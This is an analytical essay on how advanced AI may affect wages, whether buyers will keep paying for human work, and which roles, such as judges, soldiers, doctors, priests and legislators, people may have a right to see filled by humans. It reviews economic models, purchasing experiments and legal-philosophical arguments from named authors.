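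In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They object that doubling labour and compute may not double output if rare minerals stay scarce. Restrepo's comparison also starts from an economy with no automation, while today's is already partly automated, so his result does not rule out a fall from today's wages. Thompson and his colleagues cite evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to pay workers less than those workers contribute.

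In the same reply, Thompson and colleagues question whether compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Annual improvements in the performance of general-purpose processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. AI chips have not yet slowed like this, if Epoch AI's figure of 49% is right. Thompson and colleagues also cite an analysis of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. If the whole cost of automation fell 13-fold a year, or about 92%, those decades would shrink to several years, but installing and running a vision system involves many costs besides the model.

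Smith thinks the main danger to his argument is competition for energy and land. People don't need compute, but they do need energy, and AI's owners could bid up its price until people could no longer afford fuel or food. He thinks the difficulty of making chips may limit AI first. If it doesn't, he expects governments to tax AI's owners or restrict AI's use of resources. As *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out, relying on governments to step in is an argument about politics rather than comparative advantage.

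Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks wages will probably fall too low to live on eventually. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth on limited land kept most people's wages near subsistence, and wages could not stay below it for long because workers would starve. If AI can replace every worker, the lower limit becomes the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett accepts that faster innovation could keep wages high for many years. But he argues that innovation must eventually slow, since even 1% productivity growth for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. His argument from physical limits is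 strong for the very long run but has little bearing on the next 20 years.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the years before full automation. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume machines can do harder ones over time. In their model, automation initially raises wages, because people have more machines working alongside them. But it also crowds people into fewer tasks, and wages eventually fall unless society builds machines and other capital fast enough to keep labour scarce.

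Korinek and Suh define a wage collapse as the point at which a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same work. If there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is no limit, the outcome depends on the speed of automation. With the values Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, their formulas imply that wages collapse if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Below that speed wages grow indefinitely, fastest at 9%. These percentages depend heavily on the chosen values, but in this model faster automation can help workers until it becomes fast enough to make wages collapse.

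In the simulations, wages and output both grow by about 2% a year when machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a sudden burst of automation makes wages collapse, but machines still can't do some tasks, and wages recover from about the ninth year as capital catches up.

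Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that accounts for 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always remain for people. AI that speeds up research can make wages grow again after a collapse. Their model does not combine the two effects, so it cannot show which would be stronger.

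Korinek and Suh also consider a society that chooses to reserve some tasks for humans, such as those of priests and judges. If it reserves enough of them, labour stays scarce and wages can keep rising even when machines could do everything. In their simulation, a government that wants the fastest wage growth starts to hold back automation in year 14, and wages then grow steadily instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all it could have had. Reserving roles across the whole economy to keep wages up therefore sacrifices a great deal of output, although reserving a few for other reasons might sacrifice little.

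### What a policymaker can conclude

The market may well leave people some work, but there is no guarantee of which roles they will keep or how much they will earn. Smith worries that the comparative advantage in medicine could shift from people to AI and then back ten years later, after the medical schools had closed.

A high wage today is weak evidence that a role is safe. In Restrepo's model, some people earn far more than the compute that could replace them would cost, because nobody has yet found an algorithm that can do their work. Their pay drops suddenly when somebody finds one. If AI can already do the work but compute is too scarce, wages instead adjust gradually and people have time to move. A labour ministry could therefore check whether a missing algorithm or scarce compute protects each profession, and track what it would cost to replace an hour of its work with AI.

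The ministry could use those figures to warn people, but not to decide how many doctors the country should have. Doctors take a decade or more to train, so a country that wants human doctors in the 2040s may have to pay for their training in years when the market gives people no reason to apply.

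## Testing whether people will go on paying for a human

Patients would pay for Noah Smith's $2,000 appointments with a human doctor only if they preferred a human to a cheaper and better machine. The economist Alex Imas calls such work relational, meaning that buyers value it partly because a human does it. Better AI would not necessarily threaten relational work, because a machine would still not be a person, however well it did the job. But for this work to employ more than a few people, enough buyers must still prefer a human when they spend their own money.

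### Why richer people might buy more from people

*What will be scarce?*, by Imas, begins with Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making and then decided this was a mistake. It is now hiring more baristas per store, and its chief executive says ceramic cups and handwritten notes persuade customers to stay. One company's change of strategy is weak evidence, but Imas also makes a more general argument about how people spend money when machines make goods cheap.

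About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines made food cheap, and because people could only eat so much, they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services. Farming became a smaller part of the economy even though it produced more food.

Economists describe such shifts using income elasticity, which is the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1%. Suppose a household's income rises by 10% while prices stay the same. If it spends 3% more on groceries, its income elasticity for groceries is 0.3, and groceries take a smaller share of its budget. If it spends 15% more at restaurants, its income elasticity for restaurants is 1.5, and they take a larger share.

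Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, is a separate effect. A haircut takes about as long as it did fifty years ago, while a factory worker now produces far more in an hour. Barbershops have to raise pay to stop barbers leaving for better-paid jobs, so haircuts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that income effects account for over 75% of structural change, the movement of spending and jobs between agriculture, manufacturing and services. Changes in relative prices account for only about a quarter. If the same holds under AI, cheap automated goods will raise people's real incomes, and people will spend more on whatever the rich already favour. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap is wider for in-person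 dining, entertainment and education.

These figures do not show that people will pay for a human when they could choose a machine instead. A rich family hires a tutor partly because, until recently, no machine could teach a child as well. Baumol's effect may also weaken. Barbers' pay rose because other employers competed for them, but if AI takes over factory and office jobs, the people who lose them may compete with barbers for work.

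Imas accepts that the labour share may fall. He claims only that relational work will remain a substantial part of rich economies, and he worries more about poorer countries that live by making goods for rich ones. *If AI is aligned, human labor may still be needed* explains that Anton Korinek calls the work that would be left "nostalgic", meaning that employers hire people for it merely because they are human.

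### What people pay for exclusivity

Imas thinks people want some things partly because others want them and cannot have them. Imas and Madarász (2023) tested this in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* by offering a custom T-shirt to 118 people in groups of four, six or eight. In some sessions the experimenter rolled a die to decide who could not bid. Those who could bid wrote down the most they would pay and bought the shirt if a randomly drawn price was lower, so nobody could gain by misstating what it was worth to them. The median bid was $5 when some people were excluded and $2.50 when everyone could bid. Chicago Booth's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies* describes an auction with 274 people in which random exclusion also produced the highest average bids.

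These experiments measured the effect of exclusivity but not of human labour, because everyone was bidding for the same shirt. Imas and Graelin Mandel tested the two together by having people bid for art prints. A human-made print gained 44% in value from being the only copy instead of one of many, while an AI-made print gained 21%. Imas thinks the gap arises because people assume AI could always make another. He went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, saying that the number of copies made no difference to what people paid for AI prints. In both accounts exclusivity adds more value to human work, but they differ on whether it adds any to AI work.

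A premium for exclusivity could support painters and bespoke tailors, but it could less easily support mass employment. If every child had a human tutor, having one would no longer set a family apart. Parents might then compete for the most admired tutors, which would raise the pay of those few and do little for the others.

### What people say and what they pay

Many experiments have found that people prefer work they think a human made. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people liked the same painting less after learning that AI had made it, and describes similar effects for music and news headlines. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that readers rated creative writing lower even when they believed AI had only helped, and that several attempts to reduce this penalty failed. In research described by Columbia Business School, people valued art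 labelled as a joint human-AI work less than human art but more than art by AI alone.

Most of these results are ratings, though, and people lose nothing by giving a low rating. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half the readers that ChatGPT had written it and let the others believe that Brown had. Then they asked how much of a 50-cent bonus the readers would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it.

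Readers who knew an AI wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with especially low marks for authenticity. But the two groups offered almost the same amount of money, differing by 0.2 cents, and almost the same amount of work. About 37% of readers said they would pay more for human writing, or would have paid less had they known the writer was an AI. Even among them, the label did not significantly change offers. Abel and Johnson asked for offers only after people had started reading, so a label might still put buyers off before they start. They also asked in private, and some people may pay extra for human work because others can see them do it.

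AI-made 3D models sell badly on CGTrader, a website whose customers include architects, video producers and game designers. Fortune (2026) reports that AI made one in six of the models uploaded, but that these accounted for only 2.6% of sales and about 1.1% of revenue. On average, AI-made models therefore sold for less than half the overall average price. Buyers may have preferred human work, or the AI models may have been worse. An experiment can separate these explanations by varying who makes a product and what the buyer knows about it.

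### The computer-game market

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built such a market in *Creative destruction*. Across three studies, 1,025 Americans made or bought more than 1,600 computer games. In the first study, 296 people each designed three games with an AI coding agent. They began with a plain black-and-white game, such as one resembling Tetris, and had three rounds of messages to improve it, testing the latest version each time.

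For comparison, an AI model designed games without human help. It received one general request to make the basic game more creative and fun, and sent one message to the same coding agent. It couldn't play the result or revise it, which put it at a disadvantage to the human designers.

The 296 participants then became customers and said how much they would pay, up to $1, to play someone else's game for at least a minute instead of the basic one. As in the T-shirt experiment, a randomly drawn price gave them a reason to answer honestly, and the designers received what customers said they would pay. Customers offered an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the human-designed ones.

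The second study repeated the design stage with 180 professionals from creative industries, including 51 from video games. In the third, 549 new customers judged games by the professionals, the amateurs and the AI. Customers rated the professionals' games higher in quality than the amateurs', but offered 0.16 standard deviations less for the professionals' games than for the AI's. They also rated the AI's games as more creative. The most valued human games did not beat the most valued AI games, so there was no sign of a few outstanding human designers.

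Before seeing the AI's work, amateur designers predicted that their games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professional designers predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game.

To test for a preference for humans, Conlon and Schwardmann told some customers whether a human or an AI had designed each game and left others to guess. Those who had to guess offered 6.8 cents more for AI games than for human ones, and those who were told offered 6.0 cents more. The guessers could not tell the games apart. They gave AI games a 59% chance of being human-designed and human games a 58% chance. If people had wanted to support human designers, telling them who designed each game should have reduced the gap in offers by much more. Telling some customers that their payment would go to the human designer didn't raise their offers either.

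The reported p-value implies that the experiment cannot rule out a small preference for human games, worth up to about 7 cents, which would be enough to cancel the AI's lead. But the best estimate is less than 1 cent, which is too little to support a role that depends on customers paying extra.

### Why prints and games may differ

The art prints and the games both involved real money, but buyers faced a different choice in each case. A print is an object to keep and show to visitors, and part of its appeal may be the connection with the artist. The games lasted about a minute, came from strangers, and could be copied without limit. The human designers had also used an AI to write the code, so customers were choosing between AI directed by a person and AI working alone. A customer might reasonably see little difference between those two and still care a great deal whether a person painted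 a portrait.

This limits what the games can show about art, but many creative jobs are now more like the games than the prints. A designer who directs AI to make an advertisement has no unique object to sell, and few people who see it will know the designer's name. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply best to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, and are less sure about stars in music or books. They also say customers might care more about a producer they know.

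Heinrich et al. (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered an experiment in which they would auction artworks and mugs printed with poems, telling only some bidders whether a human or an AI had made the work. If the label affects bids for the artworks but not for the mugs, the premium for human work may not extend far beyond art.

### Chess, nursing and the number of jobs

Human chess players have kept their audience, but few people make a living from playing. A million people can watch the same game, and most would rather watch Magnus Carlsen than the world's five-hundredth-best player, so the audience could double without doubling the number of people who make a living this way. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, puts all arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in the sector at less than 0.6%.

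Unlike a performer, a nurse can look after only a few people at once. If twice as many patients want a human nurse, hospitals need roughly twice as many nurses. Imas therefore thinks performers are the wrong example. He points instead to education, care, hospitality, therapy and local services, and says nearly 50 million people in the United States work in relational categories like these.

The most important question for employment is whether people would pay extra for humans in these services, and experiments with T-shirts, prints and games cannot settle it. The preference for humans may well be stronger in care. A patient may come to know a nurse over several months, whereas the game designers were strangers to their customers. Someone in therapy may want to be understood by a person who has also been afraid or bereaved. But an AI therapist would be available at three in the morning and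 might remember every earlier conversation.

In many of these services, the person who prefers a human also isn't the one paying. An insurer might refuse to pay more for a human therapist if patients recovered just as well with AI, and a school district might do the same with teachers. Even a strong preference among patients and pupils would then protect few jobs unless they could pay for a human themselves or persuade the insurer or district to.

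Preferences may also change as people get used to AI. In his interview with Patel, Imas suggests that evolution could preserve the preference for human company, because people who have it are more likely to find partners and have children. But natural selection takes many generations, so this would not help anyone training as a therapist now.

### Whether new goods will absorb the money

Trammell argues that even a lasting preference for humans will probably not keep the labour share high. In the Forethought essay he starts with the best case for human work, in which people eventually have enough of everything else. One version of his model is:

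u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here u measures how well off a person is, K is the quantity of automated goods they have, L is the quantity of human services, and N is the range of automated goods that exist. More of the same automated goods helps less and less, and K can never add more than N to u. New kinds of goods raise N.

In a competitive market, a good's price reflects what one more unit is worth to buyers. In this model, one more unit of K is worth e^(−K/N), and one more unit of L is worth e^(−L). Multiplying each value by its quantity gives the spending on each, and from that the share that goes to human services. The table keeps L at 1 because the number of workers per person hardly changes. It compares an economy that stops inventing goods with one in which N grows as fast as K.

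| Automated goods per person (K) | Human share of spending, no new goods (N = 1) | Human share of spending, new goods keep pace (N = K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 17% |
| 10 | over 99% | 9% |

If no new goods appear, people soon have all the cars and clothes they can use, and they spend almost all their money on human services. If new goods keep pace, the share spent on human services falls to 9%, even though people like those services just as much.

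Trammell thinks history looks more like the last column. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. He also cites Coca-Cola Original, whose share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today because other companies kept inventing new drinks.

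New goods also compete for time. Even a free play takes up an evening, so if AI produces far better entertainment, people might refuse free tickets. Similarly, someone who strongly prefers self-driving taxis would not take one with a human driver at any price. The human service can then lose all its value, even though it is no worse than before.

Imas replies that machine-made goods displaced craftsmen because most households were too poor to turn down a cheap shirt or chair. Once such things cost almost nothing, he expects people to spend on the human element again, as the rich already do. Trammell answers in the comments that the rich have favoured human services since the Dark Ages, yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people were then, spend almost nothing on human performers. He concludes that what the rich buy now is a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they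 are equally rich, because there will be new things to buy.

Trammell has the stronger argument about performers, but the record on teaching and nursing is harder to interpret. He acknowledges that both still need human workers, and says this is because no machine has been able to replace them. He is probably right about the past, but that means we can't tell from history whether people would still choose a human teacher or nurse if machines did the work equally well.

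### When machines are the customers

Patel also warns that money could drain out of the human sector. People who earn money from other people will spend some of it on automated goods, but the companies that make those goods may eventually need only machines, energy and materials. They would have no reason to pay extra for a human barista, so much of the money might never return.

The human sector could still grow. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, including $30 billion of human services. After inflation, human services grow by 3% a year and automated production by 10%.

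| | Now | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human services | $30bn | $54bn | $98bn |
| Automated production | $70bn | $471bn | $3,168bn |
| Human share | 30% | 10% | 3% |

If the number of workers in human services stays the same and they keep the same share of the revenue, their average pay more than triples in 40 years. They could then buy far more than today's workers can, except when they have to bid against the owners of the machines for scarce things such as land in a city centre.

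How fast automated production grows depends partly on what the owners want. Trammell argues that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save more than people who spend on human services, and will eventually hold most of the wealth. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his fortune in Meta shares. Imas replies that rich people have usually wanted admiration as well as money, and have spent fortunes on things like libraries. He concedes that if wealth became very concentrated, a few exceptions could be enough to produce the outcome Trammell describes.

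### Asking what buyers would pay, task by task

Imas says economists do not yet have the data to settle these questions, and proposes a way to collect some of it. Researchers would ask people what they would pay for a service done entirely by machines, and then what they would pay if a human did one particular task. A doctor's job might become relational if patients would pay more for her to deliver the diagnosis, even if they were happy for AI to do everything else.

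In an invented example, patients would pay $60 for an appointment in which AI does all the work. They would still pay $60 if a doctor read the scans, but $90 if a doctor explained the diagnosis. The human premium is therefore zero for the scans and $30 for the explanation. If the explanation takes 15 minutes, the premium could fund a doctor's pay of up to $120 an hour, before overheads. If the premium later fell to $5, it could fund at most $20 an hour.

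The number of patients willing to pay matters too. If only one patient in ten would pay the extra $30, the clinic needs a tenth as many doctors for this task as if everyone paid. An average premium could hide this, because the average is $30 whether every patient would pay $30 or a rich tenth would pay $300 and the rest nothing.

The researchers would need to use real purchases where they could, since many of Abel and Johnson's readers claimed a preference that their offers did not reflect. In health care and schools, they would have to ask insurers and education authorities as well as patients and parents. They would also have to repeat the study, because nobody can say today how much they would spend on a human doctor once the same money could buy a treatment that does not yet exist.

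## Deciding which roles people have a right to have filled by a human

An insurer that won't pay for a human therapist disappoints a patient who wanted one, but it wrongs her only if she had a right to one. A preference for a human is a matter of taste, and people would usually give it up for enough money. But saying that a human ought to do a job means that an institution such as a court, hospital or army has a duty to provide one, even if nobody can pay for it.

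Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a pattern in legal services and content moderation, where well-off people get a human lawyer or reviewer and everyone else gets an automated approximation. This is much like first-class travel if human attention is only a preference, but if people have a right to it, poorer people are going without something they are owed.

### What Americans say should stay human

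Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure how much opposition to AI rests on its performance and how much on principle. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes their survey of 2,357 American adults, who rated occupations from a list of 940. They rated each one twice, first with AI as it is now and then with AI that does the job better than people and costs less. They also rated how morally repugnant they found the use of AI in that job, on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey collected 23,570 occupation ratings, or ten per person and about 25 per occupation.

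SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports that the public supported automating 30% of 940 occupations with current AI, and 58% with better and cheaper AI. People rejected automation on principle in only 12% of occupations (about 113). In the remaining 30% or so, they did not find automation repugnant, but better performance did not win them over. The jobs people were unsure about included bakers and sports medicine physicians. About 94% favoured using today's AI to help human workers.

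*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists the occupations at both ends of the scale, including these:

| Repugnance, from 1 to 7 | Job |
|---|---|
| 5.9 | Priests and other clergy |
| 5.9 | Childcare |
| 5.6 | Couples and family therapy |
| 5.6 | Judges and hearing officers in government agencies |
| 5.5 | Professional sport |
| 2.4 | Transport planning |
| 2.2 | Filing |

With about 25 ratings per occupation, the order of the top five means little, but the gap between clergy and file clerks is far too large to be due to chance. The 12% is a share of occupations, not workers. Childcare employs many people and some other occupations employ very few, so the share of employment could be well above or below 12%. Friis and Riley also found that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and employ disproportionate numbers of White and female workers. A government that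 reserved jobs for humans according to public feeling could therefore widen some existing inequalities.

Riley warns that these answers are hypothetical and may change once automation arrives. They may also change between generations. In Boston University's *Survey* (2022), Americans aged 18 to 34 were more open to AI replacing workers such as trial judges and religious leaders than Americans aged 55 or older were, by over 30 percentage points. We can't know from one survey whether the younger group will keep these views as they age.

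Even a stable survey result would not establish a right. The table includes athletes, for example, but nobody wrongs a spectator by racing robots. People can find something repugnant because it spoils what they enjoy, offends their idea of a good society, or injures someone, and only injury suggests a right. A majority's sense of repugnance can also be badly wrong, as it was when most Americans disapproved of interracial marriage. Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new human rights have justified them with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. A survey can help show political support and identify roles that deserve a closer look, but the moral claims need an argument.

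### Someone to answer for the decision

When a judge jails an innocent man, the public knows who did it, an appeal court can overrule her, and if she took a bribe she can go to prison. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that this accountability has value beyond preventing mistakes. A human judge commits herself to following the law and to her ruling as a correct application of it, so the people before her can hold her to both. He thinks this is partly why litigants want their day in court even when they expect to lose.

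Tasioulas agrees that whoever chose to install an AI judge can answer for that choice, but says this is a different kind of responsibility. A minister can answer to everyone for the system as a whole, but nobody answers for the decision to jail a particular man.

The argument applies at least as strongly to a soldier, because nobody can appeal against being shot. A court martial can try a soldier who kills a prisoner, which deters other soldiers from doing the same. If autonomous weapons killed far fewer prisoners than soldiers do, the aim of preventing such killings would favour the weapons. But a trial also gives the prisoner's family someone who must answer for his death, and a lower rate of killings elsewhere doesn't provide that.

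Voters can remove a legislator, mostly to stop bad laws, though they may also feel that those who impose a law should have to defend it. Accountability is a weaker reason to require a human doctor to deliver a terminal diagnosis. The hospital can answer for a wrong diagnosis, and the patient is unlikely to be thinking mainly about whom to punish. Priests answer to their church and, many believers think, to God, but a government can't enforce accountability to God and has little right to enforce accountability to a church.

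### Reciprocity between judge and judged

In a trial, the defendant explains why he acted as he did, and the judge explains whether and why the law accepts that explanation. Tasioulas calls this reciprocity, meaning that each recognises the other as able to weigh reasons and act on them. It exists between any two human beings and more fully between members of one political community, so a judge brought in from abroad would share only the more basic kind with the defendant. Juries extend reciprocity to ordinary citizens. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, adds that a jury trial is a democratic act even when a judge alone would have reached the same verdict.

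This exchange requires that the reasons a judge gives are the ones that led to her decision. Tasioulas describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. An AI judge might likewise reach correct verdicts on irrelevant grounds and then write a persuasive legal opinion to justify them. Tasioulas admits that human judges also rationalise, but replies that a human judge's stated reasons can at least be her real ones. Developers may learn to build AI whose stated reasons do produce its decisions, so this part of the argument is less secure than the part about judge and defendant sharing a human nature.

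Tasioulas takes some of these ideas from Plato's *Laws*, which contrasts two doctors. One treats slaves and prescribes without explaining or listening. The other treats free citizens, learns from them, explains the disease and prescribes nothing until they agree. Both doctors are human, though. An oncologist who reads out a terminal diagnosis in four minutes and leaves is more like the first, and an AI that listened, explained and waited for consent would do much of what Plato admired in the second. Reciprocity therefore supports the second doctor's way of treating patients more clearly than it supports a right to a human doctor.

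The argument for a human hearing also has limited force in war, since an enemy under fire gets no hearing from anyone. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) cites a German Constitutional Court ruling against a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. The court held that this would treat people as objects. That objection would apply equally to a human pilot and a drone, so having a human fire doesn't by itself respect the people who die. In religion, by contrast, a Catholic may care a great deal that the priest who hears confessions also has to make his own.

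### Consent and self-government

Citizens whose laws were made by AI legislators might be well governed, but they would not be governing themselves, much as if a wise foreign power made their laws. Tasioulas traces democracy and the rule of law to the same value, respect for people's capacity to reason about what to do. Citizens exercise that capacity together when they make their laws as equals. This is a strong reason for humans to decide which laws to pass, though not for humans to draft them. In *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo make the related argument that a rational answer is enough for many regulatory questions, but for some it matters more how the answer was reached and whom the public can hold to account.

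Citizens might vote to let AI make their laws, which raises the larger question of handing over authority. An individual's consent can also be a reason to do without a human. In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis asks whether two parties to a construction dispute could agree to be bound by an AI's ruling. He doubts that English courts would enforce it, and argues that adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgement. But if two companies with good lawyers freely choose an AI, it is hard to see how either has been wronged. People should normally be able to waive a right that protects them, unless there is a further reason to stop them, such as the risk that courts will push poor people into waiving it.

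By the same reasoning, a patient could choose to hear her diagnosis from an AI, and a congregation could decide whether it wants a human priest. This reasoning doesn't apply to a soldier's target, who hasn't consented to being attacked by either a human or a machine.

### Someone who can feel it

A dying patient may want the person who gives her the news to feel some of what she feels, not just recognise it. A hospital can require a doctor to be in the room but can't make the doctor feel anything, so a right to felt empathy would be impossible to enforce. The hospital could, however, honour a right to have a human present when she hears the news. The same applies to a chaplain or priest at a deathbed.

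Some people prefer a machine. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy program that users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. This supports giving patients a choice rather than requiring them all to see a human.

Felt empathy is a weaker reason for requiring a human judge. A judge's compassion might lead her to show mercy, but as Huq points out, mercy is by definition something nobody is entitled to. Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy out of pity, but they also sometimes kill one out of fear or anger. A legislator who has been poor may write better welfare laws, but that argument depends on results.

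### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq asks whether people have a right to a human decision when the state coerces them or refuses them a benefit. European data protection law partly provides such a right. Huq considers four kinds of justification for it and rejects each as a general basis.

The first is accuracy. He finds that machine learning usually makes fewer errors than people on tasks both can do. The machines may be biased, but so may the people who would replace them.

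The second concerns the individual's chance to take part and give reasons. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and it took a conscientious official to discover the error. A right of appeal to a human would help people like her. Huq replies that it would also help people who have no valid claim but argue well, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, and that wealth or education may determine who appeals. After a 2005 Supreme Court ruling freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. The greater variation isn't necessarily unjust, because judges may have had good reasons to treat cases differently, but Huq doubts that they did. Probation officers who overrode risk scores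 also made the predictions less accurate.

Huq's third group of justifications concerns how a state should behave, including whether it owes people reasons or treatment as individuals. But governments often act without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and officials rely on generalisations. The last group concerns wider effects, such as the possibility that keeping people involved in drone strikes slows their spread. Huq thinks audits and other institutional checks would usually deal with these concerns better than a right that individuals must invoke one by one.

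He also doesn't accept that dignity favours humans. A welfare claimant may find it degrading to have a powerful stranger go through her failings, and prefer a machine that doesn't judge her. He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one, made by a system that uses sound data and respects due process, privacy and equality. Cary Coglianese goes further in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, suggesting that people may eventually demand a right to decisions by machines.

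Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concluded that none of the justifications for such a right, from accuracy to dignity, succeeds. He would rather involve people before, after and above an automated decision, including through ways to contest it. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, had already argued for an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems.

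Huq's argument is persuasive about benefits, bail and other decisions that officials make in large numbers, but less persuasive about criminal trials, most of which he leaves out. He thought machines could not make decisions with a moral element in the foreseeable future, but that was a judgement about ability in 2020, so it can't justify reserving those decisions for humans permanently. He also admits in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to the view that a state's moral claim on its citizens depends on their taking part in its decisions about them, though he doesn't find that view compelling. It is close to the view Tasioulas defends, and evidence about error rates cannot refute it.

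### The prisoner whom a better judge would have freed

Requiring judges to be human so that they are answerable can still do great harm if they make more errors than AI judges would. Suppose 1,000 innocent people stand trial in a country each year. If human judges convict 50 of them and AI judges would convict 5, keeping the judges human sends 45 more innocent people to prison every year. Any one of them could complain that he has lost years of his life for a principle he never chose, and it would be little comfort to him that his judge was answerable.

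Tasioulas accepts that better results can outweigh the values he describes, and that reciprocity may lose all its worth if rulings systematically depart from the law. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the general argument that machines should replace flawed humans. They argue that decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations. That may be true, but the prisoner's lost years are also a moral consideration.

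Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even knowing that the human might make more errors, though she herself would prefer an algorithm. Letting defendants choose between the two would work badly, because a judge who makes more mistakes helps guilty defendants and hurts innocent ones, so asking for a human could start to be taken as a sign of guilt.

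A better response is to require both. Suppose a court can jail someone only if a human judge and an AI independently find him guilty. Anyone the AI acquits then stays out of prison, so at most 5 innocent people are jailed, and a human must still answer for each of those verdicts. But more guilty people go free, because either judge can block a conviction. The arrangement also fails if the human merely copies the AI, so it needs safeguards against that.

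The same division could work for a soldier, whose weapon would fire only if a human and an AI both judged the target lawful. A hospital could let AI make the diagnosis and have a doctor deliver it. Requiring a human and an AI to agree would not work in a civil dispute, because blocking a ruling for one party harms the other. But in criminal cases, the prisoner's complaint rules out only letting humans convict against the AI's advice, and still allows a rule that a human must agree before anyone goes to prison.

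### Which reasons survive better AI

By Susskind's test, better AI can eventually overcome any reason that depends on results.

| Reason for a human | Roles it best supports | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors or clearer explanations | None permanently | Better AI |
| Fear of punishment prevents abuses | Soldier, judge | AI that commits fewer abuses |
| Someone personally answers for the decision | Judge, soldier | AI that can commit itself and answer |
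| Judge and judged share a nature and a community | Judge, juror | AI with similar capacities and citizenship |
| Citizens make their own laws | Legislator | AI citizenship |
| Someone present can feel another's distress | Doctor, priest | AI that can feel |
| A religion requires a human | Priest | A change in its teaching |

The first two reasons fail the test. The others pass because better AI performance doesn't weaken them, but acting on them may still come to do more harm. If human judges convicted 500 innocent people a year instead of 50, the case for answerability would be just as strong, but far fewer people would accept it.

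Legislators are less exposed to this problem than judges. A defendant either committed the crime or didn't, so we can at least say what would make a verdict better. But people disagree about what laws are for, and an AI that passed "better" laws would have to settle that disagreement for them. The claim to human legislators is therefore the strongest of these claims. A defendant has a good claim not to be jailed without a human's agreement, and a person targeted by a soldier has a similar claim not to be killed without one. A dying patient has a more modest claim to human company if she wants it. A believer has no claim to a human priest from the state, but does have a claim that the state should leave the question to the faith.

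### If AI were conscious or a legal person

Whether an AI is conscious would matter most for the roles of doctor and priest. If an AI could really feel a patient's distress, a lack of empathy would no longer be a reason to exclude it, though the patient would have to believe that it did. She might still prefer a human because a human will also die one day.

Consciousness would matter less in court. Many animals are conscious but can't judge a case. Tasioulas's argument depends instead on the ability to question whether one's goals are worth pursuing. He thinks present AI lacks this ability, and that AGI as people usually imagine it would lack it too. An AI that did have it could perhaps commit itself to the law and answer for its rulings, whether or not it felt anything.

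Making an AI a legal person would not give it the capacity to take responsibility for a decision. Companies are already legal persons, and courts can fine them, but they do not serve on juries. A law could let an AI own money and compensate people it harmed, which would help the victims. But a prison sentence may not punish software that its owner can copy.

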